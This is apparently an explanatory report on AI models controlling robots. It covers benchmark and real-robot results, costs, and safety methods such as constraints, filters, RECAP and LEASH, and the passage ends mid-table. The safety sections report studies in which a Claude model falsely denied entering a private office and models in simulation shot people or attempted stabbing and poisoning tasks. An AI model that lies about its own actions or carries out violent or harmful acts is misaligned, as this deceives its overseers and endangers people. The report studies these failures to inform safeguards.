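*Embodied First Exam*, published in November 2026, is the fullest test of how much those advantages help. It runs the same tasks with and without them and reports results for 456 core tasks. The researchers kept these tasks hard by leaving out any that they judged easy or that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved.

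In the Standard setting, the agent gets only sensor readings and usually cannot reset the scene, but the simulation pauses while the model computes. In the Realtime setting, the simulation keeps running. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the simulation's exact state and reset it without limit, so the agent can practise until it finds movements that work and then submit them for grading.

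| Model | Standard (456 tasks) | Privileged (391 tasks) | Realtime (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10% | 38% | 7% |

The other four models solved between 2% and 6% of the Standard tasks. The three columns cover different sets of tasks, so the fairest comparisons use only tasks shared by two settings. On the 391 tasks with both Standard and Privileged versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the Standard versions and 77% of the Privileged ones. On the 54 tasks with both Standard and Realtime versions, it solved 23 in Standard, where the simulation pauses, and 17 in Realtime, where it does not. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4 and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

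To find out what caused the gap between 30% and 77%, the researchers tested two features of the Privileged setting, separately and together. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the tasks in a new run with neither feature, 45% when it knew the exact state of every object, 53% with unlimited resets, and 68% with both.

Perfect knowledge of where everything is would therefore close only about a third of the gap. Resets closed about half, partly because the agent could save its progress and retry a hard step without repeating the whole task. Of its successes with resets, 66% came in an episode that started from a saved state. A robot in a real kitchen can't return to a saved state after it breaks a cup.

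The difference is clearest for steps that need precision, such as fitting parts together. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 had to install the front guard of a fan. The robot held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the correct angle, when it had to be within 5 degrees, and pushing harder only moved the fan. Exact measurements usually didn't fix such errors. In new runs of 91 precise steps at which GPT-6 Astra had failed, simply trying again solved 19%, trying again with exact object states solved 21%, and trying again with resets solved 36%. Exact states helped more with 97 failures at less demanding steps, raising the share solved from 14% to 34%.

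This suggests that the model's main problem with tight fits is making the right movement, rather than seeing where the parts are. That would also explain why practice helps, since an agent with resets can learn how a part moves when the robot pushes it.

The researchers divided most tasks into stages and had other AI models label where each failed attempt went wrong. Among the Standard tests in which one stage had more failures than any other, that stage was the first one 65% of the time. Agents that reached a stage involving a change to a material, such as wiping, failed at it 66% of the time, compared with 45% for stages that moved the robot's body and 20% for stages such as opening a door. These stages appear in different tasks with different robots, so the type of action may not fully explain the differences.

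Different models also tend to fail at the same stage. In one task, which requires catching a ball in a cup twice, seven of the eight agents made the first catch and missed the second. But the three strongest models solved partly different tasks, and together they solved 48% of the Standard tests, compared with 34% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tests when run in OpenAI's Codex but 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent made only one attempt per test, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

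### How do the models do on real robots?

In the SenseTime-led report's trials on eight real robots, GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations. It worked from information that people had written for it, such as where the cameras were and how far the joints could move. Its results depended far more on the task than on the robot:

| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Picking and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
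| Folding cloth with a single arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

Because the samples are small, the true success rate could be as low as 76% for rigid objects and as high as 24% for plugs, at 95% confidence. Still, the difference is far too large to be luck. The model scored above 95% on simulated benchmarks, but those scores were little help in predicting that it would fail every plug insertion.

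The robots also failed in ways that simulations often leave out. Two of the three plug attempts on one arm ended in a collision fault that the model could not clear. A robot hand's finger joints stalled under load during repeated grasps, and the attempt stopped when the hand reached 62°C. The model had no direct measurement of the load it was putting on the joints.

Other failures happened because the camera had a poor view. A single-armed robot dropped a flower beside a vase because the opening was not visible from its wrist camera. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a view of the vase, then put the flower in. People who record demonstrations by remote control rarely move an arm to get a better view, because they can usually see the scene directly.

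*LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on matching real and simulated tasks. According to *Towards Agentic Robots*, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 real attempts at the easiest placement and alignment tasks. On 10 of the 16 tasks, it succeeded equally often in simulation and on hardware. With only three attempts per task in each setting, some of these matches could be coincidence.

The best evidence of recent progress comes from Ember-0, a test on real two-armed robots run by the robotics infrastructure company XDOF. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% over 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI model had done before on this test. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task. GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore sometimes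 complete tasks with flexible materials, although it still fails more than half of all attempts across the test.

Language models' scores on Robocurve's RoboDojo-RC, which also uses real robots, vary widely with task difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on the easiest tier. On the hardest tier, the top language model fully finishes about one task in ten, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

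### Can they control a humanoid?

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics, in which language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. A month later it added a simulated humanoid. In the company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models control a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

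GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking the robot to a goal, which every model did in every episode. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes.

Household chores were much harder. Across 90 episodes, the models put five dishes in the dishwasher, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Figure's humanoid, which uses a model trained to control robots, has loaded a real dishwasher, though without handling cutlery.

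The piano and abacus tasks involve some precise finger movements, so the humanoid results do not simply show that the models can reason about a task but not control the robot's movements. The laundry task is harder partly because cloth changes shape when the robot grips it and the robot has to put several pieces through the same opening.

### How slow and expensive are they?

When a language model controls a robot directly, computing often takes far longer than movement. In the SenseTime-led report, RoboDojo's standard limits allowed 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but an average attempt took 55 minutes of computing. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a real Unitree G1, the robot waited for the model about 90% of the time, and a single handling attempt took more than an hour.

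A delay can ruin a task even when the decision is right. In a simulated kitchen that kept running while the model computed, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set. One decision took eight seconds, and the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg was done, which charred it.

Playground estimates that RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks take about 30 minutes and $115 in model use per completed task, apparently including failed attempts. At $20 an hour, $115 would pay a person for almost six hours. Playground calculates that if the model finished nine in ten tasks instead of one in ten, each completed task would take about 3 minutes and cost $12, "purely by failing less". A single attempt therefore already takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12, and most of the $115 is spent on the nine failures for every success.

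Easier tasks cost less. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of picking out the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, so a warehouse doing 1,000 picks a day would spend about $5,000 a day.

A model trained to control robots can take over some of the work from a general-purpose model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* compared direct control with a version that could also use a trained policy, each on 50 RoboDojo episodes. Adding the trained policy cut token use from 1.13 billion to 625 million (tokens are the units of text and image data that models process). At the SenseTime-led team's rough price of $1 per million tokens, the cost per attempt would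 fall from about $23 to $12.

### What does Playground's index measure?

Playground combines results from many benchmarks into its Robot Intelligence Index, which works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

odds that A outscores B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051, about 800 points above Physical Intelligence's π0, the top model in the index in October 2024. That gap gives it odds of about 100 to 1 of beating π0. The leading model's odds against π0 doubled about every five months over two years, but Playground says they have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026.

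The odds measure how often one model would outscore another, not how often either completes a task. A model that succeeds 12% of the time outscores one that succeeds 10% of the time, but both fail too often to be much use in a kitchen. Doubling already high odds also adds few wins. Claude Fable 5.2 had odds of about 50 to 1 against π0, so it would win 98% of comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra had odds of 104 to 1, so it would win 99%.

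Progress since September was also much less steady than a five-week doubling time suggests. The lead stayed near 20 to 1 until early November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised it about fivefold in eight days. A curve fitted to so few jumps is unreliable for predicting future progress.

A more useful figure for anyone who wants to put a robot to work is the share of tasks on which the best model succeeds at least 80% of the time. Across the five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, that share rose from 17% in August 2025 to a quarter in August 2026, then to 43% by November. Progress has accelerated, but most unsupervised work requires reliability far above 80%.

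Playground believes that AI companies are now training their language models specifically to control robots, but acknowledges that public results cannot identify the cause of the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, and general intelligence does not explain the gap either. If Playground is right, the scores of the latest "general-purpose" models are weaker evidence that general intelligence alone transfers to physical work.

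### Is the gap closing, or only on slow tabletop tasks?

Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's control general-purpose language models could take over. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, thinks GPT-6 Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden changes to "just take over everything". The model is also too large to run on a robot, so it needs an internet connection. A rescue robot that lost its radio link underground would lose its controller too, unless it carried a smaller model as a backup.

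The recent gains don't seem limited to easy tasks. The average score on Ember-0, a real-robot test that includes knots and clothing, doubled in two months. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading model's odds of success on them rose 21-fold over the next three months. GPT-6.2 Astra may already be better at the plug insertions that GPT-6 Astra failed.

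Slow computing may also matter less than it seems, because a language model does not have to control every movement itself. On the real G1, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts by choosing where to go while the manufacturer's software handled the walking. In the simulated football match, the winning agents trained a fast controller before play began. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, to create simulations and training data for other models. So far, this approach has had limited success in Realtime. Agents wrote programs in almost every attempt, but the best agent solved only 31% of the tasks.

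Force control is a bigger gap in the evidence. Most of these tests score a robot on whether it moves an object to the right place, and the models rely mainly on cameras. To tighten a screw, plug in a cable or help someone out of a chair, a robot must control how hard it pushes. GPT-6 Astra's failures with plugs and the stalled finger joints suggest force control is still a serious weakness.

These evaluations barely test endurance. They score separate attempts, usually with the objects returned to their starting positions each time, so they provide little evidence of how a robot would cope with a mess it made earlier or how it would wear over time. In the SenseTime-led trials, a wheeled robot tried twice to collect flowers, and both runs ended when its torso overheated.

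## How can a robot learn from its mistakes without causing harm?

A robot can learn from its mistakes with little risk if the mistakes are minor and a person can step in before they get worse. Robots have become better at folding clothes and making coffee this way. Learning around people is much harder to make safe, because a robot can't use trial and error to learn to avoid the most serious accidents, and models often fail to act on hazards even when they identify them.

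Failures are useful because they show where the limits are. If a robot crushes a paper cup, it can learn how much force is too much, and a new cup costs a few cents. Pouring boiling water on someone's hand would be just as informative, but nobody can undo the burn. A robot that never risks a mistake avoids both accidents, but it also never finds out whether it could work faster or hold the cup better.

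### From Atari games to public roads

AI safety researchers call this problem safe exploration. Exploration means trying actions that don't look best given what the learner knows, in order to learn more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that a program learning an Atari game can only lose points or a fight with an on-screen enemy. In the physical world, exploration is dangerous because the learner can't yet predict what its actions will do.

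More sophisticated exploration could be more harmful than random exploration. A robot that twitches at random may do little damage, while one that follows a consistent but bad plan for an hour can do serious damage. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could write a rule against every possible failure. They suggested, among other approaches, starting from human demonstrations and limiting how far the robot strays from them, which is close to how many developers now train robots.

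Three years later, *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) considered programs that improve by trying many variations and keeping the best. It concluded that safe exploration might be impossible without some human oversight, and raised the question of how to use expensive human feedback well. It also noted that researchers tend to build low-risk test settings, so the problem mostly comes up outside formal research.

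Human oversight can fail too, because a person who can brake provides little protection if nobody checks that they are watching the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines two accidents involving self-driving vehicles. The developers of both vehicles advertise that they use data from cars on the road to improve their software. In both cases, US investigators blamed insufficient safety measures rather than the technical failures themselves. In one, they cited the company's "inadequate safety culture", which had made it normal to neglect the official safety procedures.

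### Putting a limit on harm

Developers can build a limit on harm into the learning process. In constrained learning, the robot looks for the behaviour that does best on the task while its average harm stays below a set level:

maximise E[R] while E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward for a task, such as points for bringing a cup quickly. C is the total cost of any harm, d is the limit, and E means the average over many attempts. A common way to solve this is to put a price, λ, on harm and maximise

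E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The training software raises the penalty λ when the average harm is above the limit d and lowers it when the harm is below, so the penalty goes up only after the robot has done too much harm. This doesn't matter in a simulation, but for a robot learning in a real kitchen, the limit would apply to its finished behaviour and not to the burns it causes during training.

An average limit can also permit rare disasters. Suppose d is $1 of damage per task. One robot does $1 of damage every time by scratching the worktop. Another burns somebody once in every 100,000 tasks, at a cost of $100,000, and otherwise does no damage. Both average $1 per task, so both meet the limit. At 1,000 tasks a day, the second robot would burn someone about every 100 days.

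Reliability figures also don't show how much harm a robot's errors would do. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that an error rate that is merely costly in a factory could be deadly in a hospital.

Developers can instead limit the average cost of the worst outcomes. For the robot that scratches worktops, the worst 0.1% of tasks still cost $1 each. For the robot that burns people, the worst 0.1% is 100 tasks in every 100,000, and one burn among them raises their average cost to $1,000. A limit of $10 on this measure would allow the scratches but rule out the burns.

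Someone has to estimate how often the worst outcomes happen. By the rule of three, a robot would have to complete about 300,000 tasks without a burn to show with 95% confidence that burns happen less than once in 100,000 tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, that takes 300 days, and the robot would have to stop learning during that time because learning would change the behavior being tested.

### Filtering out dangerous movements

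A safety filter is a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the motors. The learned policy can propose any command, but the filter replaces those that would put the robot in danger. Engineers define a quantity h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, so that h(x) is zero or more as long as the robot can still avoid the hazard, and the filter keeps h(x) from falling below zero.

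For a robot driving straight towards a wall:

h = distance − v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its maximum deceleration, and v²/(2a) is its stopping distance. At 1 metre per second (m/s), with a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 0.2 metres from the wall, h is negative and it will hit the wall.

A filter that did nothing until h reached zero would let the robot drive at full speed and then slam on the brakes. One common type, called a control barrier function, instead lets h shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left:

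dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. For the wall, this works out as an upper limit on the robot's acceleration, a(αh/v − 1). With α at 1 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the filter would act like this:

| Distance to the wall | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 m | 2 m | Speeding up by as much as 2 m/s² |
| 1.25 m | 1 m | Holding speed or slowing down |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
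| 0.25 m | 0 | Full braking only |

The robot can explore freely within these limits, which makes filters attractive for learning. But the calculation assumes perfect sensors and instant brakes. Suppose 0.2 seconds pass between the camera image and the first braking, and the distance reading can be 5 centimetres too long. The robot covers 20 centimetres before it starts to slow, so the filter needs a larger margin:

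h = measured distance − 0.05 − 0.2v − v²/(2a)

At 1 m/s, the robot now has to brake half a metre from the wall, twice as far away as before. At 2 m/s, it needs 1.45 metres.

The margin also depends on the floor. If a spill halves braking deceleration to 1 m/s² and the filter doesn't account for it, a robot that starts braking half a metre from the wall could still hit it at about 0.7 m/s.

People are harder to avoid than walls because they move. A child running towards the robot at 2 m/s covers 1.4 metres in the 0.7 seconds the robot takes to react and stop. The safe distance on a dry floor becomes 1.9 metres, which is more space than many kitchens have. Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s reduces the safe distance to about 0.8 metres, which is one reason household robots may have to be slow.

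*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters are not enough when hardware fails suddenly. A filter can command full braking, but a broken motor may not carry out the command.

Stopping is also only useful if the robot is safe once stopped. A wheeled robot on a level floor can usually cut its power and stay where it is, but a gripper that goes limp drops whatever it is holding. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Joint brakes can keep a fixed arm from sagging, but they can't keep a humanoid upright once it has started to tip. A humanoid therefore needs to lower itself in a controlled way, such as by kneeling or sitting down, before its power is cut.

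### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

Physical Intelligence has published one of the most detailed accounts of a large robot model learning from its own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, practice and human corrections.

Developers train the model on demonstrations, and the robot then tries the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when things go wrong, as in a version of DAgger.

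The developers use these attempts to train another network, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt gets a large penalty. The developers can then work out whether a stretch of movement helped:

advantage = steps expected to remain before − steps taken − steps expected to remain after

Suppose a robot making coffee is predicted to need 300 more steps. If the prediction falls to 200 after 50 steps, the advantage is +50, because the robot cut the predicted remainder by 100 steps in only 50. If the cup slips during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 400, the advantage is −150.

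The developers label each action in the data as positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise, then retrain the model on all the actions with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, its instructions include the positive label. The model therefore learns from failed attempts without copying them. In Amin and colleagues' examples, the prediction also got worse when the robot made mistakes. A robot could use the same signal to decide when to call for help.

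The method labels every correction as positive, on the assumption that the expert is always right. But Amin and colleagues found that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. Experts disrupt the robot's work when they take over, they are inconsistent, and they can't easily teach subtle things such as speed. Corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it might not find by itself.

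The robots practised folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. They improved most at folding varied laundry and making espresso, where the number of successful attempts per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by more than half. One round of practice was often enough for a significant improvement. The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

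Halving the failure rate is a large gain from practice, but a robot that succeeds 95% of the time would have to do it almost six times to reach 99.9%. The phone-packing fleet halved its failure rate more than three times in a day, although on a single repetitive task.

Other developers are adopting the approach. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops. It also treats human takeovers as examples of recovery and labels them positive, whatever the value function predicts.

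RECAP makes robots more reliable but not necessarily safer, because its reward gives every failed attempt the same penalty. An espresso that misses the 200-second limit is penalized as much as one spilled on the counter. The reward wouldn't teach a robot that spilling coffee on a person is worse than spilling it on the counter. In these tests, people kept the risk low by choosing tasks in which most mistakes do little harm and by watching some of the attempts. For more dangerous work, developers would have to add a separate penalty for harm or a safety filter.

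### Who resets the scene, and who bears the risk?

When a real robot practises a task, somebody has to put things back between attempts. If it practises 2,000 times and each reset takes a person 30 seconds, the resets alone take almost 17 hours. Unlimited resets greatly improved the results of language-model agents in simulation, but a simulated reset takes almost no effort. *Embodied First Exam* limits resets more strictly in its more realistic settings, where only nine of its 35 task groups allow any, and those nine allow between 3 and 50.

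Useful work can reduce the labour of resetting the robot's task because it supplies new starting positions. In a laundry, staff take away the folded shirts and bring more crumpled ones, as they would have done anyway. In a box factory, the next flat sheet is already waiting. People then have to step in only after failures, but failures can take longer to clear up. After a failed espresso, someone may have to clean coffee off the machine and the floor.

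The people at risk are not always the people who benefit. In a laboratory, staff can agree to work near an unreliable robot and learn how to stop it, but accidents can still happen. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) mentions a runaway robot dog that almost rammed a team of Anthropic employees during an experiment in August 2025.

A company that tests a driverless car on public roads gets data from an experiment that pedestrians can't opt out of. A home robot can also endanger people who are unable to accept the risk, such as a visiting toddler, even though its buyer can accept it.

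Developers can reduce this unfairness by separating learning from exploration. If a household robot drops a cup during normal work, developers can record the accident and use it for training without adding physical danger. The robot would add danger if it deliberately tried a faster way to carry hot tea. A company could therefore collect failures from homes, try new behaviour in its own laboratory, and send out an update only after testing it. This would be slower than letting every robot experiment, and the recordings would raise privacy problems.

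### Learning in simulation and in learned world models

A robot can make any number of mistakes in simulation without causing harm. But the skills it learns there often become somewhat less reliable outside it, as CSIRO's controller for narrow gaps did.

Simulations can also leave out the harm itself. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated tasks that include watering a plant near a power strip. The software marks the scene as unsafe if the power strip is in the wrong place, but it doesn't simulate an electric shock. This is enough to test whether a model moves the strip, but not to teach it how serious different accidents are. The paper contrasts this with OopsieVerse, a benchmark that measures mechanical, heat and liquid damage and uses those measurements in training.

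Developers can also train a network, called a learned world model, to predict what will happen after each action, and let the robot practise on the predictions. The network learns from recordings, so engineers don't have to program the physics of every cloth and liquid.

World models may predict accidents poorly because accidents are rare in most recordings. A model trained on careful demonstrations may have no examples of a pan catching fire, so its prediction of what happens next would be little better than a guess. Practice inside the model can make such errors worse. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can grab a glass at high speed without breaking it, a robot rewarded for speed will learn to grab glasses that way. World models are probably most useful for common mistakes such as missed grasps, while developers will still need rules or carefully built simulations for rare and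 serious ones.

### Making breakdowns less harmful

Even a robot that makes good decisions will sometimes break down. Nguyen and colleagues assume that some failures are impossible to predict, and try to reduce the damage they do. In their example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past somebody in a hallway holds it on the side away from the person, so that if the gripper fails, the bottle lands on the floor. The robot can still use the hallway, which a strict no-go zone around people would prevent.

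Their method gives each possible accident an expected impact:

impact = probability that the robot or its load hits something if it fails × severity

The robot adds up the impacts for everything nearby at each point on a path, and chooses the path with the lowest total of movement cost and impact. A weight, w, sets how much efficiency the robot gives up for safety.

They tested the idea in FailBench, a simulator that can inject faults such as loose joints, noisy sensors and gripper failures. A simulated arm had to pick up one object and place it on another, surrounded by objects with a severity of 2 or 10. They ran each of four paths 60 times, with a 25% chance of dropping the object, so there should have been about 15 drops per path:

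| Path | Movement cost | Predicted impact | Impact in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.35 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The formula gives path 2 the lowest total cost, at 1.71 against 1.72 for path 3. In the simulation, however, path 2 did the most damage, 14 times as much as path 3. With accurate predictions, the robot would have favored path 3 by a wide margin, so Nguyen and colleagues are too generous when they write that the predictions generally matched the simulation.

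Luck could explain part of the error, since 15 drops is a small sample. The method also estimates collisions from how much objects overlap seen from above, which ignores bouncing and rolling. The test covered only dropped objects, not a collapsing arm or a falling robot. Holding hot water away from people is still sensible, but a robot can't yet rely on this formula to choose between paths.

The method also needs a severity value for each possible accident. Spilled coffee is worse than spilled iced water, and worse still near a laptop or a baby. The researchers set these values by hand, and suggest that a vision-language model could estimate them from camera images in a real home.

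### Can a model recognise the hazards it must avoid?

ResponsibleRobotBench shows that recognising a hazard and dealing with it are separate skills. Of its 23 tasks for a simulated robot arm, ten contain a hazard the robot can deal with, such as flour near a candle it has to light. Eight have no hazard, and five have goals that are dangerous in themselves, such as cutting a battery with a knife.

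In one task, the robot had to cut fruit while a person's hand was too close to the knife. GPT-4o mini identified the danger in all 100 attempts, but it never requested help and cut the fruit unsafely every time. Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger model, did the same. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, but it requested help in 88 attempts and finished the job safely in 80. Help was a simulated action that removed the hazard, so a real robot would have needed a person to respond.

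Other failures came from incomplete plans. When GPT-4o mini had to water a plant near a power strip, it recognised the electrical hazard in all 100 attempts. In 52 of them, its first plan included putting the power strip somewhere safe but left out the step of picking it up. The strip stayed where it was, and in 32 of those attempts the robot watered the plant anyway.

Making a robot more capable can make it less safe. When the researchers made the watering can easier to grasp, GPT-4o mini's success rate at watering rose from 64% to 100%, but its rate of watering safely fell from 36% to zero. When the can was harder to grasp, some of the robot's attempts had failed before it could pour water near the strip.

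Warnings didn't reliably solve the problem. When the instructions emphasised safety, GPT-4o ended more attempts in a safe state, but the share that were both safe and successful fell by 38 percentage points. Qwen2-VL-7B improved by 28 points with the same kind of warning. If a warning keeps a robot safe by stopping it from completing tasks, such as lighting a candle, its owner may soon delete the warning.

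The models in this study date from 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so the exact rates are out of date. But more recent studies have found a similar gap between knowing about a danger and acting on it.

### Anthropic's test of text against robots

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. They presented each scenario both as a written hypothetical and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot.

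The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and warn that the results don't reflect real-world rates, so they don't show that a household robot would hand a toddler a knife three times in ten. The comparison with the written versions is more informative, because the situations were the same. The researchers conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot. They call for more work on testing and safeguarding models that control robots,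 including small models, which are the most likely to fit on a robot's own computer.

The knife and office cases probably need different safeguards. Better perception might help in the knife case if the model failed to recognise who or what was in front of it. A collision filter wouldn't help, because the robot can deliver the knife slowly without hitting anyone. The robot would need a rule against giving knives to children and a reliable way to detect both.

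Better cameras would do less to prevent the false denial, because the model already had at least some indication of where the robot had been. An automatic record of the robot's position would expose the falsehood. False reports could also spoil learning. In the π∗0.6 work, people judged each attempt, but a company with thousands of robots would be tempted to have the models judge their own attempts.

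### Requests to do harm

Some hazards come from the instructions a robot is given. In September 2026, Robocurve tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot-control model MolmoAct2 on five hazardous tasks with two-armed robots, in a benchmark called RoboHarm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials equally, that model refused the task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals.

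*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) lists stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals among the tests. The 97% in the headline is hard to reconcile with 22 refusals, which would leave at most 93%, unless some robots started the task before refusing. The doll test is also open to interpretation because stabbing a doll hurts nobody, whereas mixing bleach with the wrong chemical is dangerous no matter who asks for it.

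Models can also use violence without being told to. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in control of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance and carried on with the delivery. In a different scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

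The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce this behaviour. But a model with no shootings in 30 runs of a scene could still have a true rate of up to about 10%. The simplest safeguard is not to put a gun on a delivery robot, but a household robot will still need access to knives, bleach and a stove.

### Testing and enforcing better judgement

A test of hazard recognition shouldn't reward a robot for refusing everything. The Embodied Safety Exam, one of the nine groups of tasks written for *Embodied First Exam*, mixes hazardous requests with harmless ones. It ties its safety rules to the stages of each task, so a robot that breaks a rule can't properly complete that stage.

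Low scores on such a test would still need careful interpretation, because a robot may fail a harmless request through clumsiness. The exam's failure labels help by marking the stage at which something irreversible happened, such as a fall, or, if nothing did, the earliest mistake the agent didn't correct.

*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tests current models more broadly with RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. The tasks check whether a model refuses dangerous jobs, repairs unsafe plans, reacts to hazards that appear mid-task, resists malicious instructions, and handles risks it can recognize only by remembering earlier events. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, generally had high rates of harm.

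The proposed safeguard, also called LEASH, puts three checks around the controlling model. A separate decision model uses camera images to review the task before the robot starts, each action before the robot performs it, and every irreversible operation. The system reduced harm for all six models, in simulation and on physical robots, while largely preserving their success at the tasks and adding little time and computing.

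Extra scrutiny for irreversible actions makes sense, because a robot can retry a missed grasp but can't undo pouring bleach into the wrong bucket. However, the decision model has to detect the danger from the same images as the model it is checking, so if glare hides the label on a bottle, both models could miss the danger. A physical lock on the chemicals cupboard would still work because it doesn't depend on the images.

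## What do past failures imply for forecasts of physical AI?

Past failures give good reason to distrust confident dates for robots, but little reason to expect no progress. People have predicted household robots too early for more than 40 years, but robots outran people sooner than experts expected. Robots that handle objects have usually arrived later than predicted. Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often describe different achievements.

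### Forty years of "a decade away"

In "Robotics is always about a decade away", Bhamidipaty and colleagues plotted published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. In 1983, TIME quoted a Wall Street analyst who thought such machines were ten years from having a real market. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

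How wrong these predictions were depends on what counts as a robot. Rodney Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. If a robot vacuum counts, the analyst was about a decade too early, but if the robot has to cook or fold clothes, the prediction still hasn't come true.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to weigh this history. If something has not happened in any of n periods, the rule estimates its chance of happening in the next one as 1/(n + 2). Four decades without a general-purpose household robot would give a one in six chance of getting one in the next decade.

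But the rule takes only elapsed time into account. Robots can now do more than half of a set of chores in homes they have never entered, which they couldn't do in any earlier decade. A forecaster might think such results are five times as likely if useful household robots are less than ten years away than if they aren't. That would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The factor of five is a guess, and a sceptic might choose two, which gives 29%. With either factor, past failures lower the estimate but don't determine it.

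### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Expert surveys are easier to score because they define each milestone. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in mid-2016. Between 28 and 35 of them gave dates for each of three physical tasks:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
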